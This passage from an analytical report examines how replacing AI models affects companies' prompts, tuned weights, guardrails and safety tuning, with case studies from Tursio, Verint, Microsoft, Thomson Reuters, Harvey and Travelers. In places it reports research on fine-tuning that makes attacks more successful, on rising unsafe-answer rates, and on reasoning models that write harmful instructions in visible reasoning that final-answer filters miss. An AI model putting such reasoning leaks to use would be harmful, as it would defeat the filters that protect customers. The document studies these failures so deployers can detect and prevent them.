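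Retraining for safety may need little data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used only 30 prompts to reduce unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, while largely preserving its mathematics score. If this holds more widely, a bank could save a small set of safety prompts and reuse it at each migration. However, the study restored safety in only one model, and the same Claude model judged answers during both training and testing, so the result may partly reflect how that model scores answers.

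### Guardrails that work with any model

A guard model is a separate model that checks what the main model receives or writes. If the bank runs one on its own computers, replacing the main model does not change it, so it will judge the same text the same way. No published test appears to have kept a guard model fixed while replacing the main model, so the claim that it carries over well is an inference from how it works.

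The guardrail's protection can still change because the new assistant makes different mistakes. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of replies that leak a balance. If the old assistant produced such replies in 1% of risky conversations, customers would see a leak in 0.1% of them. If the new assistant produced them in 3%, customers would see a leak in 0.3%, even though the filter still blocked 90%. The filter could also block a smaller share if the new assistant phrased its leaks differently.

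Latif and colleagues point out that a reasoning model can write harmful instructions in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A filter that read only final answers would miss the instructions, so the bank would need to check the reasoning as well or hide it from customers.

Permissions enforced by ordinary code, such as the login check, should carry over even better than guard models. The bank could test both kinds of guardrail by running the same attacks through the old and new assistants and counting how many harmful results reached the customer with each.

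### When fine-tuning weakens safety

Less fine-tuning doesn't always hurt alignment. Shang and colleagues tuned models on harmless school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and this made attacks more successful even on models with safety training. Their main results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than those most deployers rent, but are consistent with the *DataRx* finding that ordinary tuning can make a model more vulnerable.

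A developer's own later training can also make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues tested published stages of OLMo 3's instruction-following model. On one benchmark, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after two further stages. The stages differed in both data and training goals, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the increase.

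A bank that tunes its assistant for accuracy takes this risk again with each new version, so it needs to rerun its safety tests after every training run, even if the training data has not changed.

### Ranking the four assets

The experiments suggest the following order, from the highest carry-over to the lowest:

| Asset | Result after a change of model | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Retraining restored average accuracy | Measured for film tags; inferred for safety |
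| Guardrails | No direct measurement | Inferred from their independence of the main model |
| Prompts | Task rules mostly kept working, but much of the gain from tuning the wording was lost | Measured for programming and product data; inferred for safety |
| Tuned weights | Anything from the full benefit to serious harm | Measured on models with accessible weights; inferred for safety |

Whether training data or guardrails ranks first depends on how a deployer counts the work that remains. Training data keeps its value only if the deployer retrains and tests each new model, whereas a guardrail such as a login check needs no retraining. A bank that wanted protection from the first day after a migration would have reason to rank guardrails first.

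Prompts rank above tuned weights for carrying over to a new model, mainly because any deployer can reuse them and the loss in performance is usually modest. But tuned weights can carry over better between two close versions of an open-weight model. Llama 3.1 got the full benefit of Turkish fine-tuning done on an earlier version. In contrast, Llama 3.1 70B did no better with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 than with its default prompt.

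A bank that rents a closed model loses its tuned weights when the provider retires the model. If the provider also stops offering fine-tuning, the bank can't retrain on its saved conversations, but it could still turn them into test cases or use a few as examples in its prompt.

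## What case reports show

A few companies have described in detail what they did when a provider retired a model they relied on, or how they trained their own model. Each account covers only one company, but together they show what the companies kept, rebuilt or skipped, which surveys rarely show.

### Tursio's search application

Tursio sells software that lets a company's staff question its databases in ordinary English. The software uses a model to turn each question into database operations, such as filtering and sorting, and then runs them. One question takes 33 model calls on average. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), written by Tursio employees, describes how the company kept the software running through two model retirements.

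Tursio built the application on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI deprecated that model in April 2025, with three months' notice, and Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1. Tursio might have avoided one of these moves, since OpenAI now advises businesses not to rely on preview models.

The old prompts passed all of Tursio's regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Those few failures were enough to break the automated checks on new code. Both newer models invented column names, left out sorting or grouping, and treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 also tended to do only what the prompt spelled out, so it might not sort results by date when a user asked how something had changed "over time." GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that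 Tursio's software could not read.

Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts to be more explicit. The old prompt for extracting filters had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one has an exact output format, an instruction to infer columns the user has not named, and a rule for what to return if there are no filters. Prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

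The engineers also built a test bed for future model changes, with 110 questions drawn from hundreds of production workloads. Easy questions state the operations they need, and moderate ones reword them or repeat past failures. Hard questions leave some operations implied, and several come from tests that broke when the model changed. For each new model, the engineers run the questions and rewrite the prompts that fail until all the questions pass. They then run the ordinary regression tests and extend the test bed if they find new failures.

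According to Tripathi and colleagues, the first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cuts the time to a couple of weeks. That saving of roughly six weeks is part of g in the earlier formula, the gain from a test suite at each replacement. Some of it may come from experience instead, because the engineers had already learned to write prompts for the newer models. The paper doesn't give the cost of building the test bed, so we can't tell how many migrations it would take to recover that cost.

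Tursio built the test bed to make migrations easier, so turnover clearly prompted this investment. But the test bed's questions check whether the system interprets a search correctly, not whether it reveals records that the user shouldn't see, so the case is better evidence about evaluation suites in general than about safety work.

### Verint's yearly replacement

Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions, mainly to help call-center staff during conversations with customers. When Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement, 11 other models had passed Verint's internal vetting. Casey and colleagues first dropped two open-weight models from OpenAI that could not reliably produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding examples to its prompt fixed it.

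They then compared the remaining models with Claude 3 Haiku on 200 public questions from the HotpotQA test set and 51 of Verint's own. They counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers because Verint would rather have its system decline to answer than mislead a customer.

An automatic grader marked the answers, and staff graded a sample by hand to find out how often it was wrong. On Verint's own questions, the grader passed an estimated 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of incorrect ones. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a passed answer is really correct:

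**0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71**

By the same reasoning, an answer the grader failed has a 13% chance of being correct. A model with 80% of its answers passed would have an estimated accuracy of about 59% (0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.13). Casey and colleagues repeated the calculation with many plausible error rates for the grader, which gave a range for the difference between each model and the old one. The table shows these differences in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

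| Model | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main model |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for tasks with files |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped for slow responses |
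| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped for accuracy |

Assuming even odds probably understates these differences. Staff judged about three quarters of the sampled answers to Verint's questions to be correct, so starting from 50% pulls every model's estimate toward the middle. The direction of the differences should still hold if the grader makes similar mistakes with every model.

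Casey and colleagues also tried to adapt the old prompt to Nova 2 Lite. They rewrote it by hand following the provider's advice, ran it through Amazon's prompt optimizer, and used a research tool that automatically searches for better prompts. No version was clearly better on both sets of questions. The research tool raised accuracy on Verint's questions by up to 8 points, but it also raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2.1% to 7.5% and did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA. The Amazon optimizer's version did worse on HotpotQA than the original prompt.

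Tursio had to rewrite its prompts and Verint mostly did not, perhaps because their products use the model's output differently. Tursio's software runs the output as database operations, so one wrong column name can ruin the result. Verint's model answers in prose from supplied documents, and its staff can tolerate small differences in wording. Verint's main prompt problem was with output format. Amazon's researchers also found that this part of the prompt needed revision in their experiment on product data.

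Verint can reuse its questions and hand-graded answers in later comparisons, and it plans to apply the same procedure to many of its other products. More than a dozen of its products use language models, so it can spread the cost of developing the procedure over more products than a company with one assistant could.

This case gives unusually direct evidence that turnover changes what an organization invests in. Casey and colleagues write that slow manual evaluation would be too expensive because they migrate often and have little time. They also wanted to spend as little time as possible on new prompts, to keep migrations short and cheap. Frequent model replacement encouraged Verint to invest in reusable tests and limited its work on prompts for any one model.

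The effect on safety is less clear. The vetting covered bias and privacy, but the comparison used wrong answers as a stand-in for harm and tested only English, although the product supports several languages. It would not show whether the new model handled sensitive questions worse in Spanish, for example.

### Microsoft's support for old fine-tuned models

Some customers kept fine-tuning while newer models came out. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's developer blog, reported that "hundreds of customers" had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these two models. Microsoft extended training for existing customers and said their tuned models could run until March 31, 2027. That is 11 weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date for GPT-4o and almost 32 months after the release of the version that Microsoft's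 customers had tuned.

The announcement shows enough demand for Microsoft to keep old models in service, but not how common fine-tuning is. In it, Microsoft doesn't say how many customers used the same models without tuning them, or what the tuning was for. A few heavily used applications could account for most of the tokens. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to emphasize demand, since it was inviting OpenAI's customers to move their training data to its service before a deadline of March 31, 2026.

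Microsoft's terms for GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions could make it much more worthwhile to tune a model late in its life. Customers can't tune a base model after Microsoft retires it, but they can run versions they have already tuned for another year. If the bank finished tuning three months before the retirement date, it could use the tuned model for 15 months instead of three. Assuming the model saved $10,000 a month, it would be worth about $139,000 instead of $30,000. A provider can therefore encourage safety tuning without keeping the untuned model available to everyone.

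### Three companies with their own models

Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Travelers announced specialized models in 2026. Vendors have promoted such models partly as a way to avoid what Forrester calls the "strenuous upgrade lifecycles" of models rented through the cloud. Turnover could therefore encourage companies to invest in their own models.

| Company and model | Base model | Purpose | Renewal | Safety work |
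|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, Thomson | Qwen3.5 (large version), Qwen3.6 (small version) | Legal, tax and news work | Repeatable process for new base models | Training toward a published set of values; red-teaming |
| Harvey, Tenet | Kimi K3 | Long legal tasks | New models planned, no schedule given | None described in its announcement |
| Travelers, TravelersLLM | Not disclosed | Underwriting, claims and service | No plan announced | "Responsible AI practices," without details |

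Thomson Reuters, which gives the most detail, puts its total investment at $40 million and first used its proprietary model, Thomson, to extract information from large sets of legal documents (Thomson Reuters, 2026). LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company changed its open-weight base model close to half a dozen times during the project as better ones appeared. Its head of research told reporters that the "model factory" mattered more than any individual model.

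The costs explain why the company could bear so much turnover. The final training run for the large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the $40 million total. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) write in *Thomson*, the model's technical report, that most of the money went into reusable research, engineering and experiments. They also say that later generations can build increasingly on the company's own trained models instead of starting from someone else's.

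These changes of base model were voluntary, so they don't show how Thomson Reuters would have responded to a forced retirement. The company's *Why we built Thomson* does cite independence as a motive, saying that owning the model lets the company improve it without depending on what a third party builds next.

Part of the work concerned the model's values. Researchers from the company and Imperial College London compared the base model's internal activity on prompts that did and did not trigger unwanted behavior. They used the difference to edit the weights and weaken that behavior, choosing edits that should disturb other abilities as little as possible. They then used pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that better followed the Public AI Constitution, a published statement of values based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

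Much of this could be reused with a new base model. The constitution stays the same, and some of the answer pairs came from experts who had corrected an early experimental model. The edit has to be recalculated because it depends on the new model's internal activity. According to the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page, the method worked at both model sizes, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

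The technical report's safety results are more mixed. The table gives the large model's scores, where higher is better. The middle column is for Snowdon, a version of the base model that had only the values training.

| Test | Base model | After values training | Finished Thomson model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Robustness | 66.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |

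The finished model's higher average on these tests comes entirely from political neutrality. Its other two scores are below the base model's, and Snowdon's are much lower still. The small Thomson model did better, scoring higher than its base on robustness and almost the same in adversarial testing. The company therefore has to repeat its safety tests after training each new base, as with ordinary fine-tuning.

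Some of this work was needed because of the choice of base model, not because of the company's legal products. The base was a Chinese model that scored poorly on neutrality, and the values training targeted political and historical topics on which states maintain official positions.

Harvey had for years sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes further training of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Each task has client documents and a checklist written by experts. The resulting model, Tenet, completed almost twice as many tasks in Harvey's main benchmark as the original Kimi K3.

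The tasks and checklists should work with a later model, but the tuned weights fit only Kimi K3. Training used about 150 advanced chips for two months, or more than 200,000 chip-hours if they ran continuously. The small adapter in the earlier example took four hours, so computing time is not always a minor part of retraining. Harvey has also trained two other open-weight models for narrower jobs, which suggests it doesn't expect to rely on one base model.

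Harvey trained its models to do better legal work at lower cost, not to be safer. Some of the results still count as alignment in the broad sense of making a model behave as intended. For example, one of the narrower models learned to abstain when a question did not apply to a document. A model that invents an answer instead could mislead a lawyer, much as a wrong fee could mislead the bank's customer.

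Travelers trained its own language model on more than 3 million insurance documents and uses it alongside leading general models. Rapid progress in AI changed the project but did not stop it, and one of the company's data scientists said the team kept "adapting our approach as new research came out week by week" (Travelers). Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026) quotes the company's technology chief on responsible AI, but neither she nor the company's announcement describes any safety tuning.

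All three companies had a lot of expert material that general models lacked, and they expected to use their models across valuable products. In the earlier formula, their monthly benefit b was high enough to justify the investment despite turnover. A bank with one website assistant has less to gain, and these cases don't show that it would also invest.

### Keeping an open-weight model

A company that keeps running a downloaded open-weight model can keep using the prompts, tuned weights and knowledge of failures it built up for that version. Verint's new main model is open-weight and could in principle offer this protection, but Casey and colleagues chose it for its accuracy, price, speed and availability across regions.

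Thomson Reuters could also have kept its first base model and avoided the later changes. It replaced the model repeatedly, which suggests that it valued better models more than stability. Chen, Parker and colleagues estimate that their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by leading AI companies. If rivals kept improving at that pace, a frozen version could lose its advantage on general tests in about seven months. Its advantage on legal questions might last longer, because competitors can't train on the same private material.

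An old model may be good enough for answering questions about card fees, but the bank would have to pay to run it. Suppose that safety tuning costs $80,000 and the bank would otherwise repeat it every 12 months. Keeping one version would save about $6,700 a month. If hosting the model added more than that to what the bank now pays to rent one, keeping it wouldn't be worthwhile unless the bank also valued avoiding migrations. The $6,700 might not even cover the salary of one engineer to maintain the servers and fix security problems. A company with dozens of tuned models could share the same staff among them.

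Keeping a version protects past work on it, but the bank would also have to find and fix the model's weaknesses without the provider's help. New attacks may appear after the original developer has stopped working on that version. The bank could block some of them with a guardrail and retrain the model to handle others, but both would take continued investment.

Governments and customers can also make a company stop using a model it could otherwise keep running. US lawmakers have proposed legislation to bar Chinese AI from federal agencies, and The Next Web pointed out that Harvey uses Chinese weights for lawyers' privileged client work.

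Thomson and Tenet are both built on Chinese base models, so a ban on such models could force their owners to replace their current weights or lose some customers. Thomson Reuters could apply its repeatable process to a base model from another country. A firm that had chosen an open-weight model because it would remain available, and had kept no tests or training data, would be much less prepared to switch.

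### When rules require new checks

A legal duty to test a system whenever its model changes could preserve investment that turnover would otherwise discourage. None of the five companies' accounts describes such a duty, so its effect has to be estimated from theory. The nearest parallel is Verint's internal vetting, which the company has kept despite frequent migrations.

Suppose a regulator required the bank to run $30,000 of tests whenever it changed models. The bank would spend $30,000 a year if models lasted 12 months and $60,000 if they lasted six. The shorter model life would also give it more reason to make the tests reusable. If a $50,000 evaluation suite cut the cost of each round of tests to $10,000, it would pay for itself by the third migration, which would come twice as soon with six-month models.

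But a duty to test would not necessarily protect safety tuning. The bank could meet it by testing an untuned model and adding guardrails where the model failed. It might also pay for the tests from its tuning budget, or postpone a voluntary upgrade to a safer model because of the extra cost. A rule that capped the rate of leaks would protect customers better, since the bank would have to fix failures as well as find them.

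Such a duty also depends on the bank knowing that its model has changed, and the bank might not know if the provider rerouted requests as Google does. The rule would work better if providers had to tell deployers about each replacement in advance.

### Projects that companies abandoned

Companies rarely publish accounts of customization they gave up. A team that drops a safety-tuning plan early has no results to report, and its employer has little reason to publicize the decision. Tursio and Verint had working procedures to describe, and Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Travelers had products to promote. These cases show that organizations can keep investing in customization despite model turnover, but not how often they do.

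Forrester names two visible retreats from more general models. Databricks stopped work on its own model, DBRX, because of high costs, and ServiceNow, a business software company, stopped updating its model and now supports other providers' models. Forrester doesn't attribute either decision to the retirement of a base model. Both are also poor guides to what deployers do, since Forrester doesn't describe either as a retreat from customization for one setting.

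A company may drop a customization project because models are replaced too quickly, because the price is too high, or because it doesn't need the project. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need both the proposals that companies rejected and those they approved, with the expected model life and estimated benefit recorded before each decision.
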